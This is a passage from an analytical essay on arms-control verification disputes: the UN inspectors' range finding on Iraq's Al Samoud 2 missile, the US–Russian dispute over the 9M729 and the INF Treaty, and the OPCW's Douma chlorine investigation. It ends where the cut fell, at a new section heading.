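Under the monitoring plan, the 150-kilometre limit applied regardless of payload, so if the Al Samoud 2 could fly farther than that with less weight, it was capable of exceeding the limit. The UNMOVIC working document applies the same reasoning to an earlier Iraqi project, G-1. Iraq had said that smaller fuel tanks would keep that missile within the limit, but it never installed them, and even with them the missile would have exceeded the limit with a lighter warhead.

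Iraq also described the Al Samoud 2 as still under development, which implied that the finished version might behave differently. But by February 2003, its armed forces already had about 63 of the 76 missiles Iraq had declared.

### The expert panel

In January Blix told the Council that both missiles might well be prima facie cases of banned systems, meaning they looked banned on first examination. He had asked Iraq to stop flight-testing them until UNMOVIC finished a technical review. That request needed less evidence than an order to destroy them.

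UNMOVIC's staff assessed the missiles and then called in outside experts, who met at UN headquarters in New York on 10 and 11 February. The experts came from China, France, Germany, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States. Russia's nominee could not attend. The attending experts' governments were deeply divided over whether to invade Iraq, so a unanimous finding is hard to attribute to politics.

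The panel worked from Iraq's own data. A test flight shows a missile's range only for that flight's weather, fuel load, payload and engine burn time. Engineers can calculate the range under other conditions. For example, if a missile flew without its warhead and guidance system, they can add that weight and see whether the missile would still exceed 150 kilometres.

In *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, Blix (2003) reported the experts' unanimous conclusion that both declared variants of the Al Samoud 2 could fly farther than 150 kilometres. The UNMOVIC working document applies the finding to the missile "as deployed", which directly answers Iraq's argument, because the army's missiles were not stripped-down test models. Neither the briefing nor the February quarterly report gives the range the experts calculated for the deployed missile.

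The panel did not reach a finding on the Al Fatah. Its experts wanted Iraq to clarify the data first, and UNMOVIC agreed to ask. Iraq gave the missile's range as 144 kilometres, and its army already had some early, unguided versions. According to UNMOVIC's *Fifteenth quarterly report* (2003), the inspectors did not have time to get the extra information before they left in March.

The Al Fatah's flight of 161 kilometres should have been enough to ban it on a strict reading of "regardless of payload". UNMOVIC's caution suggests that it wanted a technical assessment of the whole system as well as a test flight beyond 150 kilometres. This was fairer to Iraq than the text required, and it left the Al Fatah's case unresolved.

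### Limits on diameter and engines

UNMOVIC could have avoided most of this work by relying on older rules on the design of Iraq's missiles. In 1994 the head of the previous inspection body, UNSCOM, told Iraq to keep the diameter of its liquid-fuelled missiles below 600 millimetres. A second letter, in November 1997, banned using engines from the SA-2, a Soviet-designed anti-aircraft missile also known as the Volga, in ballistic missiles. The Al Samoud 2 broke both rules, because its body was 760 millimetres across, up from 500 in the previous version, and it ran on SA-2 engines.

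A wider body can hold more fuel. The volume of a tube grows with the square of its diameter, so widening the missile from 500 to 760 millimetres gives each metre of its length about 2.3 times the volume. The inspectors' other reason for the rule was that a wider missile might carry a nuclear warhead. Before 1991 Iraq had been designing one 800 millimetres across. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, an American group that studies nuclear proliferation, the inspectors judged that no missile narrower than 600 millimetres could carry an Iraqi nuclear warhead.

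Rules about a missile's diameter or engine are much easier to apply than a range limit. An inspector can recognise an engine by sight and measure a diameter with a tape, without having to predict how the missile might later be modified. In its 2005 report, UNMOVIC concluded that range alone is not a sufficient test for a missile under development, because the builder can later change the fuel load, the payload or the burn time.

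Inspectors could also count engines. Iraq declared importing 131 SA-2 engines, but inspectors found 231 at a single missile facility. Iraq then produced contracts for 234 and told an inspection team about another 149, which brought the total to about 380. The imports broke the UN arms embargo regardless of the missiles' range.

The main weakness of design rules is that they can ban harmless designs and miss dangerous ones. An Iraqi engineer told inspectors that the wider body made the missile more stable in flight. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, doubted this and thought the wider body could be used to add fuel and range. It also heard that Iraq already had cruise missile parts of the right width, and it found no evidence that Iraq intended to add another fuel tank. The 600-millimetre rule applied whatever Iraq's motive was, but it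 would also have banned a wide missile with a short range.

The Al Fatah shows the opposite problem. The diameter rule covered only liquid-fuelled missiles, and the solid-fuelled Al Fatah was only 500 millimetres across. Inspectors instead restricted the equipment for making solid fuel. Iraq could not have a mixer larger than 210 litres, so it had to fill each Al Fatah motor from five separate batches. UNMOVIC found that Iraq was struggling to make good motors this way, mainly because its raw materials varied in quality. The restriction made large motors harder to build, but one Al Fatah still flew 161 kilometres.

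Iraq never formally accepted the design rules for liquid-fuelled missiles, but it built no missiles that broke them until the inspectors left in December 1998. It developed the Al Samoud 2 while they were away. UNMOVIC regarded this record as evidence that the rules worked. They may have, but before they left, inspectors were also observing tests, watching factories by camera, tagging parts and monitoring imports, so the effect of the rules cannot be separated from that of the inspections using this record alone.

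UNMOVIC mentioned the two letters in its assessment but based its finding on the missile's range. This approach took longer but made it harder for Iraq to object that it had never agreed to the rule.

### Destruction of the missiles

On 21 February UNMOVIC ordered Iraq to destroy the Al Samoud 2 system, starting by 1 March. The order also covered two casting chambers, large vessels for making solid-fuel motors, which UNSCOM had destroyed and Iraq had since rebuilt. The panel had concluded that the chambers could produce motors for missiles with ranges well above 150 kilometres. Inspectors found no evidence that Iraq had used them for this, but UNMOVIC had to establish only what the equipment could do, as with the Al Samoud 2.

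Iraq accepted the order by letter on 28 February and destroyed four missiles the next day, as DW's *Iraq Complies with U.N. by Destroying Missiles* (2003) reported. Blix called the decision "a very significant piece of real disarmament". Iraq had destroyed 34 missiles by 7 March, according to his speech to the Council that day, reproduced on the website Al-Bab.

The number destroyed reached 72 missiles and 47 warheads on 17 March, according to the IAEA (2003), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Another 25 missiles and six launchers remained, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. That makes 97 missiles, more than the 76 that Iraq had declared. The declared figure may have been out of date, but inspectors depended on Iraq for the size of the stock as well as for the flight data.

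The UN withdrew its inspectors on 18 March, and the invasion began the next day.

### Why the finding did not prevent the war

The destruction order came eleven days after the panel first met, and Iraq destroyed the first missiles eight days later. This speed was possible because the parties agreed on the flight data, the limit was a single number, and one body had the authority to apply it.

Iraq was also under threat of invasion, so its compliance is weak evidence that the panel had persuaded it. Blix said on 7 March that Iraqi officials had tried in Baghdad to convince UNMOVIC that the missile was legal, but that the experts' calculations had indicated otherwise. He did not say that the officials had changed their minds. Diplomats told Dawn that the order put Iraq in a serious dilemma, since it might soon need the missiles to defend itself. A government under less pressure might have kept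 arguing for months.

The missile was also a small part of the case for war. In March 2003, Richard Speier wrote for the Washington Institute, an American think tank, that a missile with a range just under 150 kilometres could already hit targets throughout Kuwait and in parts of Jordan and Turkey. A range of 183 kilometres would have made the missiles harder to destroy, but the extra range was a modest improvement to a weapon Iraq could largely have kept by building it slightly differently.

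The more serious accusation was that Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons. In February Blix told the Council that inspectors had found none, apart from a small number of empty chemical munitions, but that an Iraqi document suggested some 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. Iraq said it had destroyed its stocks in 1991 without international supervision, but it had few records to prove this. Iraq carried the burden of proof on both the missile and the chemicals. Experts could calculate the range of a missile that Iraq had declared and handed over, but they had no comparable way to show that the missing chemicals no longer existed.

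People on either side of the argument about war could therefore use the finding on the missile. Those who already thought Iraq was hiding weapons could point to a banned missile developed while inspectors were absent, and those who favoured more inspections could point to 72 destroyed missiles. In June, after the invasion, Blix reported in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* (2003) that, leaving aside the Al Samoud 2, his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its programmes of weapons of mass destruction. He added that this did not necessarily mean such weapons could not exist.

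## Russia's 9M729 missile and the INF Treaty

In 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty with a new ground-launched cruise missile, which it later named as the 9M729. Russia denied that the missile had ever flown farther than the treaty allowed, whereas Iraq had admitted that the Al Samoud 2 flew too far but disputed what those flights showed. The United States cited the violation when it left the treaty in 2019, but it never published its records of the 9M729's flights.

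### How the treaty measured range

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987. It prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from having ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Missiles on ships, submarines and aircraft remained legal. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by June 1991, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*.

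A ballistic missile burns its fuel early in the flight and then coasts, while a cruise missile flies on wings with its engine running. The *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987), as published by the Arms Control Association, measured their ranges differently. A new ballistic missile's range was the farthest it had flown in a test. A new cruise missile's range was the distance it could cover in its "standard design mode flying until fuel exhaustion", even if it had never flown that far, so a government could not make a long-range cruise missile legal by testing it with a half-empty tank.

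The treaty also let engineers developing a cruise missile for ships test it from land first, at any range. The launcher had to be fixed, stand at a test site, be used only for tests and be distinguishable from launchers for ground-based missiles. The missile's owner also had to have no intention of using it from the ground. This last condition was hard to check at the time of a flight, because satellite photographs of the launcher would not reveal the owner's intention.

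The treaty's on-site inspections ended in 2001, 13 years after it entered into force. When American officials first noticed suspicious Russian activity around 2008, each government had to rely on national technical means and other intelligence.

### The American inference

The United States made its accusation in July 2014 but did not publicly explain it for more than four years. In November 2018 the head of American intelligence, Coats, in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, finally set out the reasoning:

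1. Russia flew a cruise missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher. This was legal if Russia meant the missile for ships or aircraft.
2. Russia flew a cruise missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher at the same site. This was legal if the missile could not fly any farther.
3. Both were the same missile, the 9M729.
4. The flights from the mobile launcher showed that Russia meant to use the missile on land, and the flights from the fixed launcher showed that it could go beyond 500 kilometres. The treaty banned any missile with both properties.

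The conclusion follows from the treaty's definition of range, but only if both sets of flights used the same missile. Either set proves little by itself, because Russia was also developing legal cruise missiles at the time and would have had to test those too. If the missile was the same, the long flights were also illegal, because the exception never covered a missile intended for use on land.

The Diplomat's *US Intelligence Chief Clarifies the Nature of Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018) suggests that this history partly explains why the Obama administration released no "smoking gun", since no single flight would have looked like a violation. Press reports based on American intelligence later described at least six flights from the fixed launcher, the longest covering 2,070 kilometres.

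Earlier American statements had made the violation sound simpler. SIPRI's *Russian and US policies on the INF Treaty endanger arms control* quotes Rose Gottemoeller, then the State Department's senior arms control official, who said in 2015 that Russia had flight-tested the missile "as a ground-launched cruise-missile system" to banned ranges. Most readers would take this to mean a long flight from a mobile launcher, but Coats described no such flight. Her statement is legally defensible, because a long flight by a missile intended for land use counts as a ground-launched test whatever launcher is used. But it gave outsiders the wrong idea of what evidence to look for.

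### Russia's account

According to Coats, Russian officials acknowledged the missile only after the United States published its Russian name in late 2017. They then said it could not reach the banned ranges. This change in their account makes their denials less credible, although governments also keep legal weapons secret.

The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* reports that Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, called the American claims "fabrications" in November 2018. He described the 9M729 as an upgraded missile for the Iskander-M, a mobile short-range system. He said Russia had fired it to its maximum range on 18 September 2017 at Kapustin Yar, a test site in southern Russia, and that it had flown less than 480 kilometres.

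On 23 January 2019 Russian officers showed foreign military attachés and journalists a launcher and a missile canister at an exhibition centre near Moscow. They compared the 9M729 with the 9M728, an older Iskander cruise missile that the United States had not accused of breaking the treaty. They said the new missile was 53 centimetres longer because it had a larger warhead and a different guidance system, and that its engine and fuel tank were practically the same. They gave its range as 480 kilometres, ten less than the older missile's. These claims are consistent with each other, because a heavier missile does not fly as far on the same fuel. But the audience saw only a closed canister and a diagram, so they could not check the size of the tank.

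The War Zone's *Russia Shows Off Parts Of Its Controversial Cruise Missile System* reports that Lieutenant-General Matveyevsky, who gave the briefing, also said that intercontinental ballistic missiles were the only missiles Russia had fired to banned ranges from Kapustin Yar in the period in question. If he was including naval missiles, this contradicts Coats, who placed both sets of flights at one site. Otherwise, his statement could be true even if Russia had flown a naval missile a long way from the same site. The United States could have answered by publishing the date and distance of a single flight, but it did not. Two months before the briefing, Coats had complained that Russia refused to discuss the fixed-launcher flights, despite the details it had received.

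SIPRI questioned the American account on geographical grounds. It argued that to test anything but short-range missiles from Kapustin Yar, Russia would need a landing area in Kazakhstan, such as the Sary Shagan range about 2,000 kilometres away, and there was no public sign of 9M729 flights there. This objection would be stronger for a ballistic missile, because a cruise missile can turn and land near its starting point after flying a long distance.

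Once Russia had acknowledged that the 9M729 existed and that it fired the missile from the ground, the missile's range in its normal configuration on a full tank would have settled whether it complied with the treaty. As evidence of that range, the United States claimed that the same missile had flown from both launchers. If the United States had confused two missiles, it would have lost most of its public case, but a 9M729 able to fly 600 kilometres would still have violated the treaty.

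### Secret evidence and allied confirmation

The United States told Russia much more than it told the public. According to the Congressional Research Service, the State Department's 2018 compliance report lists the information American officials had given Russia, including the Russian designation of the mobile launcher's chassis, the names of the companies that developed and built the missile and launcher, and the history and coordinates of the tests. The officials had also described Russian attempts to disguise the programme.

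Russia complained that the United States was refusing to provide evidence. Coats replied that Russia kept asking for more in order to learn how the Americans had detected the violation. Both claims could be true. A list of coordinates shows Russia where the United States thinks a missile flew. An intercepted recording of the missile's telemetry might prove how far it flew, but handing it over would also help Russia block the next interception. American negotiators had avoided saying which encrypted telemetry they needed under SALT II for the same reason.

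That is a reason to protect recordings, but a weak one for withholding from the public what Russia already knew. Other countries might have learned something about American surveillance from the coordinates, but the outline Coats gave in 2018 contained little that seems too sensitive to release in 2014. In the meantime, outsiders could do little more than compare official statements.

Pavel Podvig, an independent specialist on Russian nuclear forces, told The Moscow Times (2017) that Russia might interpret the treaty differently, and that he was fairly confident this was not "a blatant, deliberate violation". Coats later described a test programme that seemed designed to deceive. The public evidence available in 2017 could not rule out either view.

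Another possibility is that Russia fired a naval missile from the fixed launcher and a different, shorter-range missile from the mobile one, and that American analysts might have mistaken them for the same weapon. Some public details fitted this. Russia's Kalibr naval missile is about eight metres long and the 9M729 on Russia's diagram was less than seven, and a retired American general had said that the offending missile's launcher closely resembled the Iskander's. After the Moscow display, American intelligence officials told a journalist that the canister and launcher on show did not belong to the offending missile, which was larger. That would explain the difference in length, but a larger missile needs a larger launcher, and nobody outside government had seen one.

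American allies could look at the secret evidence. In November 2018 the Dutch government announced that it had confirmed the violation independently, and German intelligence services judged the American evidence convincing. The German judgment tests the American reasoning more than the American data, because an analyst given a mislabelled recording will probably repeat the mistake. The Dutch confirmation is stronger evidence if it used separate data, but the Dutch government did not publish any data.

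The allies' agreement carries some extra weight because European governments had the most to lose if the treaty collapsed, which gave them good reason to look for flaws in the accusation. But Donald Trump had announced in October that the United States would withdraw. By the time the Dutch and Germans spoke, disagreeing in public would have split NATO with little chance of saving the treaty.

Outsiders could also try to calculate the range. Fabian Hoffmann, a missile analyst, did this in 2025 in The Insider's *With neighbors like these*, using the length that Russia itself had given. From a drawing published by a Russian state news outlet he estimated that the missile had room for about 433 litres of fuel. High-density jet fuel of that volume weighs about 407 kilograms. The engine should burn about 188 kilograms an hour at a cruising speed of 800 kilometres an hour, so

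range = (407 ÷ 188) × 800 ≈ 1,730 kilometres

At the same rate, a flight of 480 kilometres needs only about 113 kilograms of fuel, little more than a quarter of what Hoffmann thinks would fit. Even if his estimates for the engine and the tank were fairly inaccurate, the missile's range would still exceed the limit. He concludes that the burden of proof lay with Russia.

Hoffmann acknowledges that, by this calculation, the older 9M728 would have a range of about 1,300 kilometres even if the 9M729's extra 53 centimetres were all fuel tank. Either the 9M728 also violated the treaty, although the United States never accused Russia of this, or Russian designers fill much less of these missiles with fuel than he assumes. An official who had seen inside one of the missiles could tell which explanation is right.

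### The Special Verification Commission and the proposed exhibition

The treaty created a Special Verification Commission to resolve questions of compliance. Either side could call a meeting, but as in the other joint commissions, nobody had a tie-breaking vote. Unlike UNMOVIC, the commission could not act without the accused government's agreement.

The United States first raised the missile with Russia in 2013 but did not call a commission meeting until October 2016. The two sides met that November and again in December 2017. After the second meeting they agreed that the treaty was important, but Russia still denied that the 9M729 had flown to banned ranges.

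In January 2018 Steven Pifer of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggested that Russia could help resolve the dispute by exhibiting a 9M729 to American experts under procedures worked out in the commission. The experts would look mainly at the size of the fuel tank, and Russia could cover parts that had no bearing on range. Governments had made similar arrangements before. The New START treaty provided for the United States to show Russian experts that its B-1 bombers could no longer carry nuclear weapons, and the Joint Verification Experiment had let each side measure the other's nuclear test.

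Pifer also proposed addressing Russia's own complaint by letting Russian experts open some of the launchers at American missile defence sites to see that they held defensive interceptors. The United States had one such site in Romania and was building another in Poland. Both used the Mk-41, a launcher essentially the same as the one American warships use to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. Russia argued that the sites could therefore launch Tomahawks from land, which the treaty prohibited, but the United States denied it.

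That would have shown what was in the launchers on the day of the visit, but Russia objected to what they could fire. The American case against the 9M729 was also about what a weapon could do, and each government wanted to apply that standard mainly to the other. The American complaint was stronger because the United States claimed to have observed the 9M729 in flight, while Russia argued from the resemblance between two launchers.

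Russia at first refused to show the missile. In December 2018 Ryabkov said that an inspection was not justified, politically or technically, and called American requests "extremely intrusive", according to Reuters' *Russia Says it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile* (2018). He added that any inspections should take place in both countries. A government that had violated the treaty would have had an obvious reason to refuse, but a compliant one might also have refused if it thought, as Russia said it did, that the United States wanted to leave the treaty anyway.

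At talks in Geneva on 15 January 2019, Russia changed its position and offered to display the missile and show that it could not reach banned ranges, if the United States would show that the Romanian launchers could not fire cruise missiles. The United States rejected the offer. Andrea Thompson, the under secretary of state for arms control, said that an inspection could not confirm the missile's range and that Russia had to destroy it.

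Her objection is partly right. Experts who measured the tank and the engine could have estimated a fairly good upper limit on the missile's range, as Hoffmann's arithmetic shows. But they could not have known whether the missile in front of them was the same as those in Russia's battalions. To find out, they would have needed to choose missiles at random from Russian bases, which the offer, as the press described it, did not include.

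Thompson had also been more flexible a month earlier, in December, when she said that Russia could comply by changing the missile so that it no longer exceeded the range limit, in a way the United States could verify, according to Reuters' *Russia Must Scrap or Alter Missiles to Comply With INF Treaty* (2018). If American experts could verify a modified missile's range, they could presumably have learned something from examining an unmodified one. The United States did not propose a more thorough inspection in response, and no further talks were planned. Because a withdrawal had already been announced, neither side had much reason to take risks to settle the technical question.

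### Withdrawal and the Russian moratorium

US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in "material breach" on 4 December 2018 and gave it 60 days to comply. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave formal notice of withdrawal. Russia suspended its own obligations the same day, and the treaty ended on 2 August. No outside body had to approve the finding. The treaty let either party leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its "supreme interests".

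The violation may have done little military harm. James Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, told the Senate in 2017 that it would not give Russia a significant military advantage. He worried more that tolerating it could undermine other arms control agreements. Russia already had sea- and air-launched missiles that could hit the same European targets. By Nitze's test of military significance, verification had arguably worked. Trump also wanted to leave because China had never joined the treaty and was building missiles of the kind it banned, and no evidence about the 9M729 could have removed that reason.

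After the treaty ended, Vladimir Putin promised not to deploy missiles of the banned ranges in any region until American ones arrived there. NATO rejected the offer because it believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729. Liang (2025) reports in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* that American officials had told allies in 2019 that there were four battalions. In October 2020 Putin proposed inspections to show that Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, had no 9M729s, in exchange for visits to the American sites in Romania and Poland. The inspections would have shown where the missile was, but not how far it could fly. The United States later showed interest in discussing such measures, then broke off talks when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

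Russia abandoned the moratorium on 4 August 2025. Its foreign ministry cited American deployments of ground-launched missiles, including the army's Typhon system in the Philippines. Typhon fires Tomahawks from a version of the Mk-41. This partly supports the Russian view that the launcher could work on land, although Typhon has its own supporting ground equipment and does not show what the site in Romania could do before 2019.

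### The missile's use in Ukraine

Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said in October 2025 that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine. A second Ukrainian official said Russia had launched 23 of the missiles since 21 August and two in 2022, according to Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025). A military source said one missile flew more than 1,200 kilometres on 5 October before hitting Lapaiivka, a village near Lviv in western Ukraine. Ukraine's prosecutors later gave the same distance, which is two and a half times the range Russia had stated.

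Reuters' *Ukraine images indicate Russia used missile at heart of nuclear pact collapse* adds physical evidence from early 2026. Ukrainian law enforcement sources supplied ten images of debris from four western regions, and some fragments bore the marking 9M729. Jeffrey Lewis, an American missile specialist, thought the images appeared to show the missile. Analysts at Janes, a British defence intelligence company, thought it highly likely that they did. Reuters could not verify where or when the photographs were taken, and Russia's defence ministry did not answer its questions.

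All of this evidence comes from a country at war with Russia, and the 1,200-kilometre figure also depends on Ukraine knowing the launch point. But Lapaiivka is more than 600 kilometres from Russian territory, so a 9M729 fired from anywhere in Russia must have exceeded the old limit to reach it. To deny that the missile exceeded the limit, a sceptic would have to suppose that the debris was not from a 9M729, that it came from somewhere else, or that Russia fired the missile from outside its territory, for example from Belarus. None of the reports suggests a launch from Belarus.

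William Alberque, a former NATO arms control official, called the reports "proof" that the United States had been right and said that some experts who had doubted it should apologise. The War Zone's *Russia's Treaty-Busting Screwdriver Cruise Missile Used Against Ukraine* (2025) quotes him but cautions that Russia's use of the missile was still not certain. Podvig noticed that the strikes had begun 17 days after Russia dropped its moratorium, and inferred that the moratorium had been real. The two reported launches in 2022 count against his inference, if Ukraine identified the missiles correctly.

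If the reports are accurate, the 9M729 had a range in 2025 that the treaty would have banned. This does not prove that it had such a range in 2019, because Russia was free to enlarge the missile's fuel tank once the treaty ended. By Hoffmann's figures, flying 1,200 kilometres takes about 282 kilograms of fuel, which would fit easily inside the missile Russia described in 2019. For Russia's original account to be true, its engineers must have built a missile with room for far more fuel than it carried, then enlarged the tank without changing the missile's name. That is possible, but it is much more likely that the missile's range always exceeded the treaty limit.

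The reports give no dates, distances or launchers for anything Russia flew before 2015, so they are not direct evidence of the test flights that Coats described. But they make his account more believable, because a military would normally test a missile near its full range before deploying it, and a fixed launcher was the only land-based launcher from which Russia could have done so before 2019 without an obvious breach. They also make it much less likely that the Americans had mistaken a short-range missile for a long-range one. The flight records that could confirm the tests are still secret in both countries.

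## The chemical weapons inspection at Douma

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning such weapons, investigated reports that cylinders of chlorine gas had fallen on two apartment buildings in Douma, a Syrian town near Damascus, on 7 April 2018. Its inspectors collected the evidence themselves, unlike in the 9M729 case, where nobody outside the American and Russian governments could examine the missile's flight records. Some OPCW staff then disagreed about what the Douma evidence meant.

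### Access to the two buildings

Government forces had besieged the area around Douma since 2013, and by April 2018 the town was the last part of it in rebel hands. Reports of a gas attack began to spread on the evening of 7 April, during a heavy bombardment. Videos showed dozens of bodies in a three-storey building. A yellow cylinder lay on its rooftop terrace with one end in a hole in the floor. A similar cylinder lay on a bed in an empty building about 400 metres away, in a room with a hole in its ceiling. The rebels negotiated their surrender the next morning. On 14 April the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites in response to the reported attack, before any inspector had seen either building.

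The inspectors reached the rooftop cylinder on 21 April and the bedroom cylinder on 25 April. Security concerns had delayed them for several days, according to The Quint, an Indian news site, and people feared that someone might clean up the evidence. Russian military police were guarding both buildings by then. The fullest account of the physical evidence is a later report by the OPCW (2023). The OPCW compared photographs taken on different dates and found that, before the inspectors arrived, somebody had turned the rooftop cylinder and removed most of the metal frame beside it. It considered these changes immaterial. That is reasonable for the chemical analysis, but the frame's position could have helped show how the cylinder landed.

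Chlorine gas reacts away within hours, so the inspectors looked for the compounds it leaves behind. They took 44 samples from the rooftop building and 20 from the other, including wood, concrete and fabric. They also interviewed witnesses. The OPCW later received reliable indications that medical staff and rescuers had faced threats, and some people evacuated from Douma had destroyed evidence because they feared being searched. Syria kept the cylinders and told the OPCW in July 2021 that an air strike had destroyed them.

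### The 2019 finding

The inspectors' fact-finding mission had to determine whether a chemical weapon had been used, but not who had used it. Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019) summarises the graded wording of the mission's final report, published on 1 March 2019. The mission found "reasonable grounds" for believing that a toxic chemical had been used as a weapon. The chemical was "likely" chlorine gas, and it was "possible" that the gas had come from the cylinders.

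"Reasonable grounds" is a low standard of proof. The mission was more confident that someone had used a weapon than that the weapon was the cylinders, the only candidates anyone had found. These judgments are consistent, because evidence that a weapon was used may not identify it, but they left the cylinders' role open to dispute.

*Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission*, by critics of the investigation, argues that the mission attributed every observation to a chemical attack without considering any competing explanation. It also argues that the mission merged all witness testimony into one account without analysing the discrepancies.

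Syria and Russia said that rebels and the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue organisation, had staged the scene with Western support. At a 2020 briefing recorded by the United Nations (2020), Maxim Grigoriev, head of the Foundation for the Study of Democracy, presented testimony from 15 witnesses to dispute that an attack had happened. Russian officials had at first said that their specialists found no sign of poison, but by May 2019 Russia no longer contested that the cylinders may have contained chlorine. The dispute was then increasingly about how the cylinders had got there.

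The OPCW's member states voted in June 2018 to create a separate team to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Syria and Russia called the team illegal and did not cooperate, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Chemical weapons watchdog blames Syrian air force for Douma attack*. The team could not visit Douma. It reviewed data from 70 samples and statements from 66 witnesses, and in its 2023 report it examined in detail the theory that the attack was staged.

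### Chlorine gas or bleach

Household bleach also leaves chlorinated compounds, so someone might have poured it around the cylinders to imitate a gas attack. The identification team's chemist looked for traces that bleach would not leave. Phenols, a family of compounds found in materials such as concrete, take up chlorine atoms one at a time, and a phenol that already has three does not readily take a fourth. Chlorine gas can add the fourth, but no published study shows that bleach can.

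A laboratory found phenol with four chlorine atoms in concrete from the room under the rooftop cylinder. Concrete from across the street contained only phenols with one or two chlorine atoms, and a control sample from 20 metres away from the building had no reportable amount of any of these compounds. Gas spreading from the roof would produce this pattern.

A third party collected the most telling concrete sample on 8 April, and an OPCW laboratory did not receive it until 24 July, so it is not ideal evidence. The inspectors' own sample from the edge of the hole contained only the three-chlorine form, which bleach can produce, but they found the four-chlorine form in a pillow cover and paint they had collected from the bedroom. Conifer wood from both buildings also contained a pair of compounds that no single chemical except chlorine gas would produce together. Scientists had not yet reported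 this effect in 2018. To fake this result, someone would have had to treat the wood with acid and bleach in separate steps, rinse it in between, and guess which pieces the inspectors would sample.

This is strong evidence against bleach, but it does not show that the cylinders fell from the sky. If someone had carried full chlorine cylinders upstairs and broken them open, the samples would probably look much the same. Investigators needed to examine the physical damage to tell whether the cylinders had been dropped or carried.

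### The fall of the cylinders

In May 2019 a website published an internal "Engineering Assessment" by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector who had helped take measurements in Douma. He thought it more probable that someone had placed both cylinders by hand.

His argument about the roof depends on speed. Ignoring air resistance, an object that falls from height h lands at a speed of

v = √(2gh)

where g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. Henderson's simulations assumed a fall of at least 500 metres, which gives about 99 metres per second. At that speed the cylinder should have gone right through the roof. Since it had stopped in the hole, he inferred that someone had put it in an existing crater.

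The identification team replied that Henderson had given no reason for choosing 500 metres. If a fall from that height would have done too much damage, the cylinder may have fallen from a lower height. The team's experts matched the damage to an impact at about 55 metres per second, which implies a fall of roughly 175 metres if the cylinder hit the terrace directly.

Russia said Syrian helicopters stayed above 2,000 metres over towns to avoid ground fire, a premise Henderson's argument had lacked. If no helicopter flew below that height, neither cylinder can have fallen from one. The identification team had itself suggested, in a report on an earlier daytime attack, that flying at about 4,000 metres would reduce the risk from ground fire. The team answered that the Douma attack took place after sunset, and that the pilots and analysts it consulted considered a height of up to 1,000 metres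 feasible. It asked Syria and Russia for flight records, which could have supported the Russian claim, but received none.

Henderson had a better argument, which does not depend on altitude. A blow hard enough to break reinforced concrete should also have marked the steel that struck it. *OPCW Forced To Pay Damages To Whistleblower*, a blog post by the307 that calls the attack a false flag, quotes his later book, which describes the rooftop cylinder's "smooth unsullied nose". The post also quotes an unpublished draft of the mission's interim report, in which the team said it could not satisfactorily explain why the cylinders had only moderate damage when the roofs were so badly broken.

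The frame around the cylinder may answer Henderson's point, because it had a steel plate 20 millimetres thick at the front, which could have absorbed much of the impact. The team did not test this directly. It describes dropping replicas from 16 metres to find out whether someone could have thrown a cylinder from a neighbouring building. Dropping a replica from 175 metres onto a copy of the roof would have been a better test of Henderson's point.

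Other rooftop evidence is hard to reconcile with an empty cylinder placed in an old crater. The cylinder's paint bore the imprint of a metal mesh on the terrace, and its valve had sheared off. A video taken about an hour after the attack shows the cylinder with a white coating. The coating was gone by the next day, and the team interpreted it as frost, which forms when liquefied gas escapes quickly. If so, the cylinder emptied on that roof that evening. Anyone staging the scene would have had to carry up a full cylinder, which weighed nearly 300 kilograms with its frame, during a bombardment without being noticed.

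Henderson argued that the cylinder found in the bedroom could not have fitted through the hole with its valve intact. The team estimated that the cylinder and frame were originally 167.5 centimetres long and the hole was 166. The impact had bent the fins and torn the tail of the frame, which shortened the cylinder and frame to about 150 centimetres.

He also doubted that the cylinder could have bounced onto the bed, which was not under the hole. The team thought it "conceivable" that the cylinder had turned over after breaking through, hit the floor slowly and bounced. It added that the cylinder was no less likely to end up on the bed than anywhere else in the room. The bounce is the least convincing part of the case for an air drop. The team's point about the bed answers the suspicion that it is too neat a place to land, but does not show that so heavy an object could bounce that far.

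The team also had to explain why one cylinder landed nose-down and the other almost flat. Its trajectory expert simulated nearly 80,000 falls. In one pair of simulations, changing the cylinder's angle on release from 101 to 105 degrees was enough to turn a flat landing into a nose-first one. A single helicopter could therefore have dropped both. But a model this sensitive can reproduce many different landings, so the fact that it reproduces these two is only modest support. The speed needed to break the roofs is better evidence, because it rules out most other ways of delivering the cylinders:

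| Rival explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Someone dropped the cylinders from a taller building | The rooftop building had no taller neighbour. At the other site, a 16-metre drop gives about 18 metres per second, and breaking the roof took at least 50. |
| Fighters fired them from an improvised mortar | The fixed fins were wider than the cylinders, so a barrel would have had to be far larger than any known in the war. |
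| An explosion made the holes earlier | The damage did not match an explosive charge, and the walls near the rooftop hole lacked the expected fragment marks. |
| An aeroplane dropped them | The damage indicated a much lower horizontal speed than an aeroplane's. |

### The toxicologists' objection

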